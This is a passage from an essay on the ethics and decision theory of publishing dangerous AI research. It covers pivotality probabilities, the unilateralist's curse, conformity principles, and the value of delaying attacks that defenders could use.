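Suppose each of the ten other groups will publish with the same probability *p*, and that they decide independently. The probability that three particular groups publish and the other seven don't is *p*³(1 − *p*)⁷. There are 120 ways of choosing three groups from ten, a number that mathematicians write as C(10,3). The chance that the researcher is pivotal is therefore

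C(10,3) *p*³(1 − *p*)⁷ = 120 *p*³(1 − *p*)⁷.

The table gives the result for several values of *p*. The last column is the chance multiplied by $110 million, the damage assumed in the earlier example.

| Chance that each other group publishes | Attacks happen even without her paper | Her paper is pivotal | Expected damage from her paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3% | 5.7% | $6.3 million |
| 30% | 35% | 27% | $29 million |
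| 50% | 83% | 12% | $13 million |
| 80% | 99.9% | 0.08% | $87,000 |
| Unknown, all values equally likely | 64% | 9.1% (1/11) | $10 million |

The chance peaks at 27 per cent when *p* is 30 per cent, because three of the ten groups then publish on average. When *p* is 80 per cent, eight publish on average, and the colleague who told her not to bother is almost right. Her chance of being pivotal is also fairly low when *p* is 10 per cent, but in that case it is because the attacks will probably never happen.

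In the last row, she has no idea what *p* is, so she treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The chance that three of the ten groups publish is then exactly 1/11. One way to see this is to draw eleven random numbers between 0 and 1, one for *p* and one for each group. A group publishes if its number is below *p*. Since *p* is equally likely to have any rank among the eleven, every total from zero to ten publishing groups is equally likely. Exactly three groups publish if *p* is the fourth lowest, which has a chance of 1/11.

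Her ignorance makes the figure more than a hundred times higher than if she were sure that *p* was 80 per cent, because she can't rule out values near 30 per cent, where her paper is quite likely to be pivotal. But ignorance lowers the figure for someone who would otherwise have put *p* at 30 per cent. Treating all values of *p* as equally likely is also a substantial assumption. Budolfson allows that it might suit someone who knows only the average effect of an act, but replies that people in real cases generally know more.

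The groups are unlikely to decide independently, since they may submit to the same conferences and depend on the same funders. Suppose a new conference policy will lead either all ten groups or none of them to publish, with a 30 per cent chance that all do. Each group still has a 30 per cent chance of publishing, but it is now impossible for exactly three to publish, so her chance of being pivotal falls from 27 per cent to zero.

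Correlation can also raise a researcher's chance of being pivotal. Suppose there is a five in six chance that *p* is 90 per cent, and a one in six chance that some shared worry lowers it to 30 per cent. The average is still 80 per cent, as in the fourth row of the table, but her chance of being pivotal is about 4.4 per cent instead of 0.08 per cent. Nearly all of that chance comes from the case in which the worry lowers *p*. A researcher who thinks everyone else will publish should therefore ask what might stop most of them at once.

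Her choice may also affect whether others publish. If a rival would publish only if she did not (a case of pre-emption), her silence changes nothing. If her paper would prompt one more group to publish, it causes the attacks when either two or three others would have published anyway, so the chance rises from 1/11 to 2/11. Kagan says that one buyer's influence on others is often significant and may be decisive, but he leaves it out of his calculation.

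A high estimate of *p* can also be self-fulfilling, since all eleven groups may publish if each expects the others to. Aylsworth and Pham illustrate the importance of such expectations with two diners, Jack and Jill, either of whom can have an animal killed for dinner. On a consequentialist view, Jill should refrain if she assumes that Jack won't do it, but she may do it too if she assumes that he will.

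### From a chance to an expected loss

When *p* is unknown, the expected damage from her paper is one eleventh of $110 million, or $10 million. The bookkeeping proposal that Kagan rejected also assigned her a $10 million share when all eleven papers were already public, even though her silence could no longer prevent anything. The expected damage, however, falls to zero once she knows that four of the others have published.

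Suppose, as before, that her paper would save some companies $1 million. Withholding has the better expected result if her chance of being pivotal is above 1/110 (just under 1 per cent). If the groups decide independently, this is true for any *p* between about 5 and 70 per cent, so she needs a precise estimate of *p* only if it is near one of those limits. Hedden makes a similar point about meat. If a chicken's suffering outweighs the net pleasure of eating a hundred chickens, buying one is wrong even if the purchase is expected to add only about a hundredth of a chicken to production. Showing that the purchase's expected effect is smaller than average is therefore not enough to defend it.

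The damage may come in stages. If a third published method costs companies $10 million, a fourth another $60 million and a fifth another $40 million, she multiplies each amount by the chance that her paper triggers that stage, and adds the results. The sum is $26 million at a *p* of 30 per cent, slightly less than before. At 80 per cent it is about $270,000, three times the earlier figure, because the last stage is closer to the number of published methods she expects.

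If every total is equally likely, the expected damage from publishing doesn't depend on where the stages fall. Staying silent leaves between zero and ten papers public, and publishing leaves between one and eleven, with a 1/11 chance of each total in either case. The totals from one to ten are equally likely either way, so publishing only replaces a 1/11 chance of no papers with a 1/11 chance of eleven. The expected damage is therefore one eleventh of the damage that all eleven do together. This is why Kagan can equate the expected effect of an act with the average effect, and why Budolfson can resist the equation by pointing to evidence that makes some totals more likely than others.

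### Contributions too small to notice

These calculations require that one paper can sometimes change the outcome, since otherwise its expected effect would be zero. Parfit's drops of water seem to be contributions that never change the outcome on their own. In an early version of the case, in Parfit (1981), *Correspondence*, the donors pool their water because much of it would evaporate if each carried a pint to one wounded man. Pooling gets more water to every man, but it also makes each gift a waste if benefits too small to notice don't count.

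Spiekermann (2014), in *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects*, distinguishes harm that arrives at a tipping point from harm that grows gradually, and thinks the gradual kind is the real difficulty. Kagan denies that many acts can together cause pain if none of them makes any difference to it. He imagines a torture machine with a thousand switches, each of which raises the current too slightly for the victim to notice. The victim reports no pain with every switch off and agony with every switch on, so his answer has to change somewhere in between, if only from a firm "no" to a hesitant one. Kagan infers that the pain must have felt different at that switch.

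In *No Free Lunch*, Barnett describes Nefsky's reply to two versions of Kagan's argument. The version without the victim's reports resembles the sorites, the puzzle in which removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, although removing all of them does. Philosophers disagree about how to solve that puzzle, so Kagan cannot simply assume that one step must make the difference. The version with the reports assumes that they match the victim's feelings perfectly. In *Making a vague difference*, Gunnemyr (2024) judges that Nefsky found serious shortcomings in Kagan's argument but did not show that its conclusion was wrong.

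Hedden defends the conclusion without relying on the reports. If each state of the machine were exactly as painful as the one before, the last would be exactly as painful as the first. Since it isn't, at least one switch must change how painful the state is, even if the victim can't tell which. He says he doesn't need to solve the sorites, because that puzzle is about when the vague word "painful" begins to apply, and he is asking how painful each state is. Spiekermann thinks experienced pain may not work this way. In a row of colour patches, each patch can be impossible to tell apart from the next, although the ends of the row look different. He would rather give up the assumption that only an act's own effects can make it wrong.

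Barnett argues that a single drop of water must sometimes affect how much someone suffers, without relying on verbal reports or a sorites series. Ten thousand thirsty travellers stand on a staircase, one to a step. The canteen on the bottom step holds one drop, the next holds two, and so on up to a full pint at the top. Each traveller then moves down a step and gets one drop less, except the one at the bottom, who moves to the top and gets the full pint. If a single drop never matters, nobody suffers more and one person suffers much less, so total suffering falls. But there is still one traveller on every step, and if they all feel thirst in the same way, the total can't have changed. So a drop must matter somewhere on the staircase. This does not prove that every drop matters, so a donor may still have only a chance of making a difference.

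A single publication usually makes a more distinct difference than a single drop. A method either gets attackers into a type of network or it doesn't, and a vendor either has a patch or doesn't. Companies can count the resulting break-ins and losses, so the dispute about unnoticeable pain has little bearing here. Even a paper that only makes a known attack slightly cheaper can tip someone into attacking. If a thousand criminal gangs have budgets spread evenly between nothing and $100,000, cutting the cost of an attack by $100 lets one more gang afford it on average. The colleague's argument is stronger if the paper only repeats what attackers already know.

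### Whether any problem remains

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell thinks there was never a real problem. In *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013), he argues that either many contributions each make a very small difference or a few trigger large changes, and that the expected value is much the same either way. *Five Fallacies of Collective Harm* (2021) lists the mistakes that he thinks lead people to keep seeing a problem. One is treating a tiny chance as no chance. Another is claiming that a system responds to large changes but not to small ones, even though enough small changes add up to a large one.

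People also generalise wrongly from the first contribution, for example by concluding that a fourth published attack will do no damage because the first did none. They assume that the facts are vague because the word "insecure" is, although the number of networks that attackers have entered is exact. Finally, they think that there is no threshold because luck affects where it is. If staff holidays decide whether a security team can handle three new methods or four, the threshold exists but is hard to predict.

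In *Emergence and Incremental Probability* (2022), Chappell explains that he later found the argument clearer in terms of probabilities. Put this way, it doesn't require identifying the paper that made the difference. If attacks are more likely after eleven papers than after none, at least one of the papers must have raised the probability.

This is a good answer to the claim that eleven papers could together cause great harm even though none of them affected its probability, but it doesn't show that this researcher's paper is one that matters. Budolfson's objection still stands, because he is willing to assume that every case has thresholds and denies only that the chance of hitting one is always high enough.

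Hedden finds two kinds of case in which the appeal to thresholds and expected value fails. In the first, infinitely many people each have a switch, and everyone goes to hell if infinitely many of them flip theirs. One more flip can't turn a finite number of flips into an infinite one, so it adds no expected harm. This case doesn't apply to researchers, because there are only finitely many of them.

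The second involves parity, which could apply to the researcher's case. Two outcomes are on a par if neither is better but they are not exactly equal. Someone choosing between a philosophy job and a journalism job may find that an extra $100 for one of them doesn't settle the choice. The extra $100 would settle it if the jobs were exactly equal. Suppose that each new paper exposes some hospitals to attack but helps some banks defend themselves, and there is no precise way to weigh one against the other. Then it could be that no single paper makes the world worse, and so there is no threshold to cross, even though eleven papers are clearly worse than none.

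Hedden's solution uses the cancellation described above. If the researcher is completely uncertain how many of the ten others will publish, publishing replaces a 1/11 chance of no papers with a 1/11 chance of eleven and changes nothing else. No papers are better than eleven however one settles the hard comparisons, so she should withhold. This argument relies on a disputed theory of choice. Hedden cites the philosopher Miriam Schoenfield's rival principle, which permits either option when a person is certain that neither will bring about more value. His solution may also fail if the researcher has a good idea of how many others will publish.

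### What the researcher would have to find out

To estimate her chance, the researcher needs to know how many groups have a result that could stand in for hers, how likely each is to publish, and what could change several groups' decisions at once. Preprints show who has already published, and she can ask the others about their plans, though asking may reveal that she has something to hide. Their answers could greatly raise or lower her estimate. Suppose she thinks each of the ten groups is 80 per cent likely to publish, then learns that six have dropped the work. If the remaining four are still 80 per cent likely to publish, the chance that exactly three do rises from 0.08 per cent to 41 per cent.

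The threshold is harder to estimate. It depends on how many attackers can use the papers and how many attacks defenders can handle, and the defenders may not know their own limits. She can still be pivotal when she doesn't know the threshold, and the uncertainty can raise her chance. If the other groups are each 80 per cent likely to publish and the threshold is equally likely to be any number from two to six papers, her chance of being pivotal is about 0.7 per cent, eight times her chance when she knows the threshold is four.

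She also needs to estimate the damage on each side of the threshold and compare it with what defenders would gain from her paper. If a single paper would be enough to enable the attacks, hers changes the outcome only if all ten other groups withhold theirs.

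## When a single publication is enough

The attacks on company networks needed four papers, but a single publication is enough for some capabilities. For example, once a developer publishes an AI model's weights, anyone can download and run the model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) treats such releases as irreversible, because users can copy, modify and share the weights without the developer knowing. Well-funded attackers might have gained the capability another way, but Commey points out that opportunistic attackers usually have no other way, so a public release gives them nearly the whole capability at once.

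Not every open release makes a new dangerous capability available. When OpenAI tested its open model gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on practical questions relevant to biological weapons. But existing open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI performed about as well, so releasing gpt-oss-120b may have added little.

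When one publication is enough, a single other publication makes the researcher's silence pointless, which may seem to strengthen her colleague's argument. But she also has a new reason for doubt, because if nobody else has published, perhaps the others saw a danger that she has missed.

### The most optimistic judge decides

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine scientists working on an HIV vaccine who accidentally create a strain that spreads through the air. Publishing might help others prepare defences or help someone build a weapon. Most of the group think publication is too risky, but one well-meaning member disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference. The details are soon widely known, so only his judgement has any effect.

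The unilateralist's curse is the tendency for an act to be done too often when any one of several well-meaning people can do it alone. It arises when the outcome depends only on whether at least one person acts, not on who does. Each person relies on a private estimate of the act's value, and these estimates contain errors. The curse can arise even if nobody is biased towards acting.

In the paper's model, publishing has a true value *V*, which is negative if publication would do more harm than good. Each of *N* people sees *V* plus a random error and publishes if the sum is above zero. The errors are independent and follow a bell curve centred on zero. If *F*(*x*) is the probability that an error is no greater than *x*, the chance that one person publishes a harmful result is

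*p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*),

and the chance that at least one of the *N* does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

If the harm equals one standard deviation of the errors, so that *V* is −1, each person has about a 16 per cent chance of misjudging the result badly enough to publish it. The chance that at least one of them will publish is about 50 per cent with four people and 82 per cent with ten.

If ten researchers independently estimated the value of publishing a result, the average of their estimates would probably be close to the truth. The highest estimate would be about 1.5 standard deviations too favourable on average, and the result comes out if the researcher who made that estimate decides to publish. Economists call the same problem in auctions the winner's curse. The bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win it, and so pays too much.

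Bostrom and his co-authors give some historical examples. Only four governments are thought to have known how a hydrogen bomb works until the magazine *The Progressive* worked out the mechanism and published it. The staff believed that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, and it is still debatable whether publishing was a mistake. Thomas Austin, a landowner, made a clearer mistake in 1859, when he did what many other people could have done but hadn't, and brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia. He expected them to do little harm, but they destroyed large areas of farmland.

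### Ten researchers with the same result

Suppose ten researchers have the same result, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to publish. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, so there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one publishes.

Suppose that one of the ten is about to publish but reconsiders. If she holds back, the result stays private only if the nine others also hold back, which has a probability of 0.9⁹, or 39 per cent. This is her chance of being pivotal, as in the previous section but with a threshold of one. If a norm shared by the whole field halves everyone's error rate, her chance rises to 63 per cent. The last column of the table multiplies this chance by the $110 million of damage assumed earlier.

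| Each researcher's chance of wrongly publishing | Result comes out | The nine others all hold back | Damage her restraint should prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | 13% | $15 million |
| 10% | 65% | 39% | $43 million |
| 5% | 40% | 63% | $69 million |
| 1% | 10% | 91% | $100 million |

When one paper is enough, greater restraint by the others can therefore only make hers matter more. When the attacks needed four papers, it could also make hers matter less, because the total might never get near four.

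Secrecy is a weakest-link good, a term the economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983) defined in *From weakest-link to best-shot*. Everyone gets only the smallest amount of such a good that anyone provides, as when a flood wall protects a town only up to the height of its lowest stretch. One careless holder of a secret likewise undoes the care of the rest. With a best-shot good, everyone gets the largest amount that anyone provides. People are less tempted to leave the work to others when the good is weakest-link, because nobody else can make up for their own failure. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* with participants who moved in turn, and found that free riding was lowest for weakest-link goods and highest for best-shot ones. This is mildly encouraging for a field that wants to keep something quiet, although researchers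 can rarely watch one another's choices as players in a sequential game can.

Conversely, if she expects the others to be careless, withholding her paper does little good. Suppose, as before, that her paper would save some companies $1 million. On these figures, she should publish if each of the nine others is more than about 41 per cent likely to do so. She should also publish if 45 or more others have the result, even if each is only 10 per cent likely to release it. So when a single publication is enough, the colleague's argument can succeed only if the field is large or careless.

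All this assumes that the researchers err independently. If they all rely on the same mistaken assessment of the danger, they may all decide to publish, and the research would then come out even if one of them changed their mind.

On their own, people seem to correct only partly for the unilateralist's curse. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including AI researchers, doctors and elected policymakers. Participants often acted when their own evidence only slightly favored acting, even though others might know more. Some held back because they didn't want sole responsibility if things went badly. That reluctance was usually too weak to offset the curse, but it did reduce excess action when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high. Neither condition holds for a researcher who suspects that dozens of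 groups have her result and is unsure how dangerous it is.

### Conforming without revealing the result

To counter the unilateralist's curse, Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which someone acting for the common good should become less likely to act alone, by enough that the group no longer acts too often. They describe three ways to follow it, but each is hard for a researcher with a dangerous result because she may be unable to tell anyone what she has found.

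One remedy is for the ten researchers to share their data and reasoning, which may bring them to agree. But sharing information may be the very act in dispute, and each new person a researcher tells can also publish alone. If she tells five more people, each with a 10 per cent chance of wrongly releasing the result, the probability that it comes out rises from 65 to 79 per cent. Arguing in public over whether to release something also draws attention to it. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) makes the same point about late attempts at secrecy. She does best to consult people who already have the result, if she can identify them, or to describe the danger to one or two discreet people without giving the method.

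Second, she can correct her own estimate without consulting the others. Sensible bidders at an auction offer less than they think the item is worth, because they win only when everyone else values it less. Likewise, she can ask how good publication would be if hers is the most favourable of the ten estimates. Suppose she starts out thinking that publication is equally likely to be useful or harmful, and that each researcher judges correctly nine times out of ten. Her favourable judgement makes it 90 per cent likely that publication is useful. If one equally reliable colleague has independently decided against it, the probability falls to 50 per cent, and a second independent refusal lowers it to 10 per cent.

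Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious people should be if the true value of an act varies as widely as their errors in estimating it. If two people are able to act, each should require an estimate of at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero before acting, and if four are able to, at least 1. If the ten researchers in the table's second row all required an estimate of 1, the chance that any of them would publish the harmful result would fall from 65 to about 11 per cent. Even a useful result with a true value of only half a standard deviation would still be published more than 97 per cent of the time, because only one of the ten would need to rate it highly enough.

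A researcher often can't tell whether other groups have judged a result too dangerous to publish, because she usually sees only that they haven't published it. They may not have found it yet, or may still be writing it up. According to the paper, most people probably couldn't carry out the full calculation either.

A result stays secret only if every researcher who has it withholds it, and a group that must be unanimous may make a bad decision together. In *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) studied juries that must be unanimous to convict, a rule that seems to protect the innocent. A juror's vote makes a difference only if all the others vote guilty, so she may infer that they have seen good evidence, set aside her own doubts and vote guilty too. In their model, unanimity can produce a high rate of both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals. Similarly, ten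 researchers who each assume that the others know better might bury a useful result that most of them privately wanted to publish.

The third way is for her to keep her own opinion but let the group decide what she does. Almost any rule that gives one person the decision would remove the group's bias towards acting. Even a deliberately silly rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would cut the chance of wrongful publication from 65 per cent to 10 per cent, that person's own chance of being wrong. A majority vote would cut it to about 1 in 7,000 if the ten members err independently, because at least six would have to be wrong. But they would need to know something about the result to vote sensibly.

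A researcher could instead imagine a vote among everyone able to publish, and publish only if she thinks most would be in favour. This way she doesn't have to reveal the research to anyone. People tend to overestimate how many others agree with them, but the rule would probably still help somewhat. She could also defer to an existing institution, such as a journal that can screen papers in confidence. National rules would leave a gap, because the country most favourable to publication would decide for the rest.

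Researchers can also agree on restraint before anyone has a result to hide. In 1974 American microbiologists paused research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where they broadly agreed on guidelines. Such a pause covers a class of experiments, so researchers can join without disclosing a finding. This seems the most workable form of restraint for dangerous AI research, but it doesn't help someone who already has a result and has no agreement to follow.

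The outcome of any of these votes, real or imagined, depends on who takes part. If only people with the result can vote, the vote excludes those who dropped the work because they thought it too dangerous, which tilts it towards publication. It also excludes the companies the attackers would target.

### Objections to conformity

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but thinks that institutions already deal with many of the cases. A scientist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on to the next stage of development, because later stages exist to catch such dangers. An entrepreneur whose idea most people think worthless can try it, and will usually fail. Both examples depend on someone being able to stop the mistake later, which nobody can do once thousands of people have downloaded a model's weights. Armstrong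 says that the curse matters most for rare catastrophes, poorly regulated areas and new technologies. He put future AI, but not the AI of 2016, in all three groups.

The historical objection is more awkward, and the principle's own proponents raise it. In a working paper version of *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) admitted that conformity might have required Galileo to stop promoting the view that the Earth goes round the Sun. The published version drops Galileo but keeps Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War when most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. In both versions, they concede that it is not at all clear that conformity would have made history go better.

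"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" suggests several reasons why past dissent seems to have been beneficial. People may remember the dissenters who turned out well and forget the rest. Past dissenters may also have been lucky, and their successes need not be independent evidence, since they could all reflect a single large bet on science that happened to succeed. Or people may once have deferred too much to authority, and the curse partly made up for it. If earlier dissenters were lucky, the researcher should still conform. If the curse was offsetting excessive deference, conforming could make matters worse wherever people still defer too much.

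Academic AI researchers have little of that deference to offset, because their careers reward publication. Employees of a company that keeps its work secret for commercial reasons may be in a different position, but one who thinks the public should know about a danger can often reveal that it exists without releasing the method. Ellsberg's leak informed people about a war without giving anyone a new weapon, so it is weak evidence about whether to publish a dangerous method.

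The blog post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that independent dissent generally does more good than harm. Loyalty, fear of punishment and the difficulty of finding better ways to do things already discourage dissenters, and a general rule of conformity would discourage them further. One of its examples is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. Petrov is an odd example because he may have averted a war by declining to report the warning as genuine.

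The post makes an exception for weapons technology because, it says, the dangers are widely understood and well-meaning people acting alone are at most a minor factor. The exception clearly covers a finished attack tool. But it's doubtful that well-meaning people are only a minor factor in AI research, where they publish methods that help both attackers and defenders. A commenter makes the better point that Galileo and Ellsberg didn't share the aims of those who wanted them silent. The curse applies to people who share aims, so these cases are weak evidence against the principle. By the same reasoning, the researcher need not defer to rivals who keep quiet only to protect a product.

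Conformity can also give the most cautious person a veto. Bostrom and colleagues recognise this as the same curse in reverse, and give the example of the UN Security Council, where any one of five countries can block a resolution. If ten reviewers could each veto a useful paper, and each independently made a wrong objection 10 per cent of the time, they would block it 65 per cent of the time. A researcher who withholds her own copy of a result can block its publication only if she is the sole holder, since anyone else who had it would be free to publish.

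In 2013 researchers reported what they took to be a new type of botulinum toxin, type H, that no existing antitoxin could neutralise, and they kept its genetic sequence out of public databases. Lewis, Millett and colleagues recount that this severely limited the number of groups that could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received samples of the bacterium, they found that an existing antitoxin worked. The caution delayed the correction of this mistake, but if the sequence had been as dangerous as it first seemed, nobody could have withdrawn it after publication.

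This asymmetry favours withholding when the worst case is a catastrophe. Lewis, Millett and colleagues think uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, because underestimating it tends to do more harm than overestimating it. They still lean towards at least limited disclosure of the toxin, which at worst would have become a terrorist weapon, but they want a stronger justification for publishing work that might help someone make vaccine-resistant smallpox.

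The asymmetry is weaker when the result is also a defence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes the opposite of the curse, in which one state finds a way to keep advanced AI under control and shares it, and others adopt it. In this best-shot case, a single publication could protect everyone. If such a method also made AI systems more capable, a researcher who withheld it could still release it later, but she could not undo an accident it would have prevented in the meantime.

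## What delay is worth when others will publish anyway

The researcher can delay the attacks even if all ten other groups are certain to publish their methods for breaking into company networks eventually. Four papers are enough for the attacks, so they will happen whatever she does. Her chance of being pivotal is therefore zero, which seems to support her colleague. But if she stays silent, the attacks will begin after four more papers, rather than the three needed if she publishes today.

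### How long one researcher's silence lasts

The delay depends on how fast the others publish. If each of the *n* other groups publishes at a constant rate of λ a year, a group that hasn't published yet is equally likely to do so in any given week and takes 1/λ years on average. The attacks begin once *k* papers are public.

1. If the researcher publishes now, the attacks begin when *k* − 1 of the others have published.
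2. If she never publishes, they begin when *k* of the others have. Her silence adds the wait between those two papers.
3. During that wait, *n* − *k* + 1 groups have yet to publish. When several independent events each have a constant rate, the earliest of them arrives at the sum of the rates, which here is (*n* − *k* + 1)λ.
4. The average wait is one divided by that rate, so the average delay is

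1/((*n* − *k* + 1)λ).

If λ is 0.5 per year, each group takes two years on average to publish. With ten other groups and a threshold of four papers, the attacks begin after an average of 8.1 months if she publishes and 11.5 months if she doesn't. The difference of about 3.4 months, or 1/3.5 of a year, is the average wait for a fourth paper from the seven groups that haven't yet published.

| Papers the attacks need | Groups yet to publish during the wait | Average delay from her silence |
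|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2.4 months |
| 4 | 7 | 3.4 months |
| 7 | 4 | 6 months |
| 10 | 1 | 2 years |
| 11 | 0 | Permanent |

In a crowded field the delay is very short, about 20 days with forty other groups and a threshold of four papers. It is longer if other groups also hold back. If three of the ten groups drop the work for good, her silence delays the attacks by six months instead of 3.4. These figures are averages. In the four-paper case, there is a one in four chance that the delay lasts less than a month and a one in ten chance that it lasts about eight months or more.

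The formula assumes that the results are interchangeable, that the groups publish independently, and that they all eventually publish. If a new AI model lets all ten finish in the same week, her silence delays the attacks by a few days at most. If some of them might never publish, her silence could prevent the attacks altogether, and her chance of being pivotal is the probability that it does. The formula also assumes that she is ready to publish today. If she would publish at the same rate as everyone else, she has only a 4 in 11 chance of being among the first four, and the average delay from her silence falls to about 1.2 months.

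The rate of 0.5 is an illustration, and a real estimate would need evidence on how soon others rediscover a result. Uncertainty about the rate lengthens the expected delay, because lowering the rate adds more months than raising it by the same amount removes. If λ is equally likely to be 0.25 or 1, the expected delay is 4.3 months, compared with 2.7 months at the average rate of 0.625.

### What the extra months can buy

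Delay reduces the total harm when the harm will end on a fixed date. Suppose the attacks cost companies $110 million a year until new equipment replaces the vulnerable networks three years from now. If the attacks start 3.4 months later, companies save about $31 million. Now suppose companies begin repairs only once the attacks start, and the repairs always take a year. The attacks then last a year whenever they start, so her delay only postpones the damage. At 5 per cent interest, postponing a $110 million loss by 3.4 months is worth about $1.5 million, not much more than the $1 million that her paper would save some companies.

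The value of a delay depends heavily on whether anyone uses the time. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the gap between the most advanced models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer". She thinks restrictions can't hold back a given level of capability for long, because the cost of reaching it falls so quickly. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today can often run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. Controls would have to become more and more invasive, yet they would become less effective.

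Toner would therefore accept modest delays and use them to prepare. For example, governments could help operators of critical infrastructure rework their security, or stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic. She points out that much of this work doesn't involve AI. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm from AI capabilities while taking as given which ones exist and how they spread, and this work fits that definition.

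The two ways to lengthen the buffer are to delay the date when a capability becomes widespread and to predict that date earlier. A researcher who withholds her method can still help with prediction by warning that cheap attacks of this kind are coming.

Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short, or the defences too hard to build. She fears, among other things, a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. The researcher's method is such a technique, since it works on a freely downloadable model. Publishing it could end a buffer defenders thought they still had.

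Delay can also give people time to make decisions. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* calls it "adaptation lag" when safety and governance measures fall behind fast-changing capabilities. It argues that slower proliferation gives people time to establish safety practices before more actors reach the frontier and coordination gets harder. A delay of 3.4 months is too short for most legislation, but a conference could change its submission rules in that time. If the new rules persuaded some of the ten groups to hold back, the delay would grow.

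### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

Withholding also keeps the result from defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe set out the factors that decide which side gains more from a publication. For attackers, they ask two main questions:

- **Would they get the knowledge anyway?** They might discover it themselves or learn it from one another.
- **Could they use it?** Some papers contain everything an attack requires, while others are useless without a large further investment. Defensive knowledge can also help attackers, as when the design of a detection system shows them how to evade it.

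The same questions apply to defenders, along with three more: how many extra people would work on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it would be to spread. The owner of a website can fix a flaw for everyone at once, but replacing locks or changing people's habits takes much longer.

The value of delay can differ for each part of a publication. A new insight matters most to skilled people who couldn't quite have reached it themselves. Code matters more to less skilled people, because experts could rebuild it from the paper. Trained model weights matter to people who can't afford the training. The researcher might therefore publish her general finding and withhold the code, though later work by others may make the finding easier to apply.

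Disclosing a software flaw is usually the better choice, because a patch removes the flaw completely and many programs update themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a 2003 paper that showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary one. Its author admitted that no simple remedy was fully effective except giving up master keys. The case for disclosure is even weaker in nuclear engineering, because a centrifuge blueprint doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

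Some researchers warn the AI field against borrowing its disclosure norms from computer security. People on both sides of the debate over GPT-2 borrowed them. OpenAI called its staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure", using a term from computer security. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, cited security research to justify publishing his own team's language model immediately. Aaron Gokaslan, who had replicated GPT-2 with a fellow student, objected that OpenAI was delaying for several months, when delays for software flaws often last about one month.

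Shevlane and Dafoe think such arguments often fail for AI, because its misuse tends to exploit how people deal with one another, which is usually harder to fix than software. Tools that detect AI output only partly solve this problem. The team behind Grover, a model that writes fake news, found that articles that got past an initial filter by their detector were harder to detect. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases. They don't consider the other benefits of openness, which could still justify publication.

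AI has since weakened the case for the usual disclosure norms in computer security too. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) says that giving vendors a deadline to fix a flaw before it is published, typically 90 days, works when attackers don't already know the flaw, vendors patch it before someone rediscovers it, and users install the patch before attackers can use it to work out the flaw. AI agents now make rediscovery easier, and attackers can turn a patch into an attack in hours rather than days or weeks.

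The researcher's result has something in common with both fields, because vendors can patch each flaw her method finds, but nobody can patch the downloaded models that will keep finding more. A private report would help most if it led to a defence against the whole class of attack.

### Whom restriction delays

Commey models a laboratory's choice between restricting a dangerous AI model and publishing its weights. If the laboratory restricts it, sophisticated attackers find an adequate substitute at a rate of λ<sub>S</sub> a year, and ordinary defenders at a rate of λ<sub>D</sub>. Each rate is the sum of the rates for the separate routes to a substitute, just as the ten groups' publication rates added up in the delay formula. Restriction delays defenders more than attackers if λ<sub>S</sub> is greater than λ<sub>D</sub>.

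Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 a year for attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of 1.05 and 1.43 years. Attackers gain access first about 58 per cent of the time. The model also discounts later years at 35 per cent a year. After discounting, attackers lose 0.77 years of access under restriction and defenders lose 0.95.

The laboratory may still have good reason to withhold its model, because attackers may gain more from each year of access than defenders do. In one of Commey's examples, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the model is five times as useful to attackers as to defenders, so release still adds more to the attackers' capability over the first year. Release also helps opportunistic attackers, who rarely have another way to get the capability. The people whom withholding delays most may therefore include opportunistic attackers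 as well as defenders.

Commey compares four policies for a laboratory: keeping control of the model and selling access to it, giving chosen defenders a head start before publishing the weights, publishing the weights immediately with safeguards that skilled users can remove, and publishing them immediately with few restrictions. At the baseline values, a head start of 1.72 years does slightly better than immediate release with safeguards. Commey warns against treating that length as a recommendation because it is close to the two-year maximum allowed in the analysis.

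The baseline values are illustrative, so Commey also tested 2,048 combinations of values for thirteen inputs, then repeated the test with narrower and wider ranges for each input. The table shows how often each policy came out best.

| Policy | Reference ranges | Wide ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender window, then release | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
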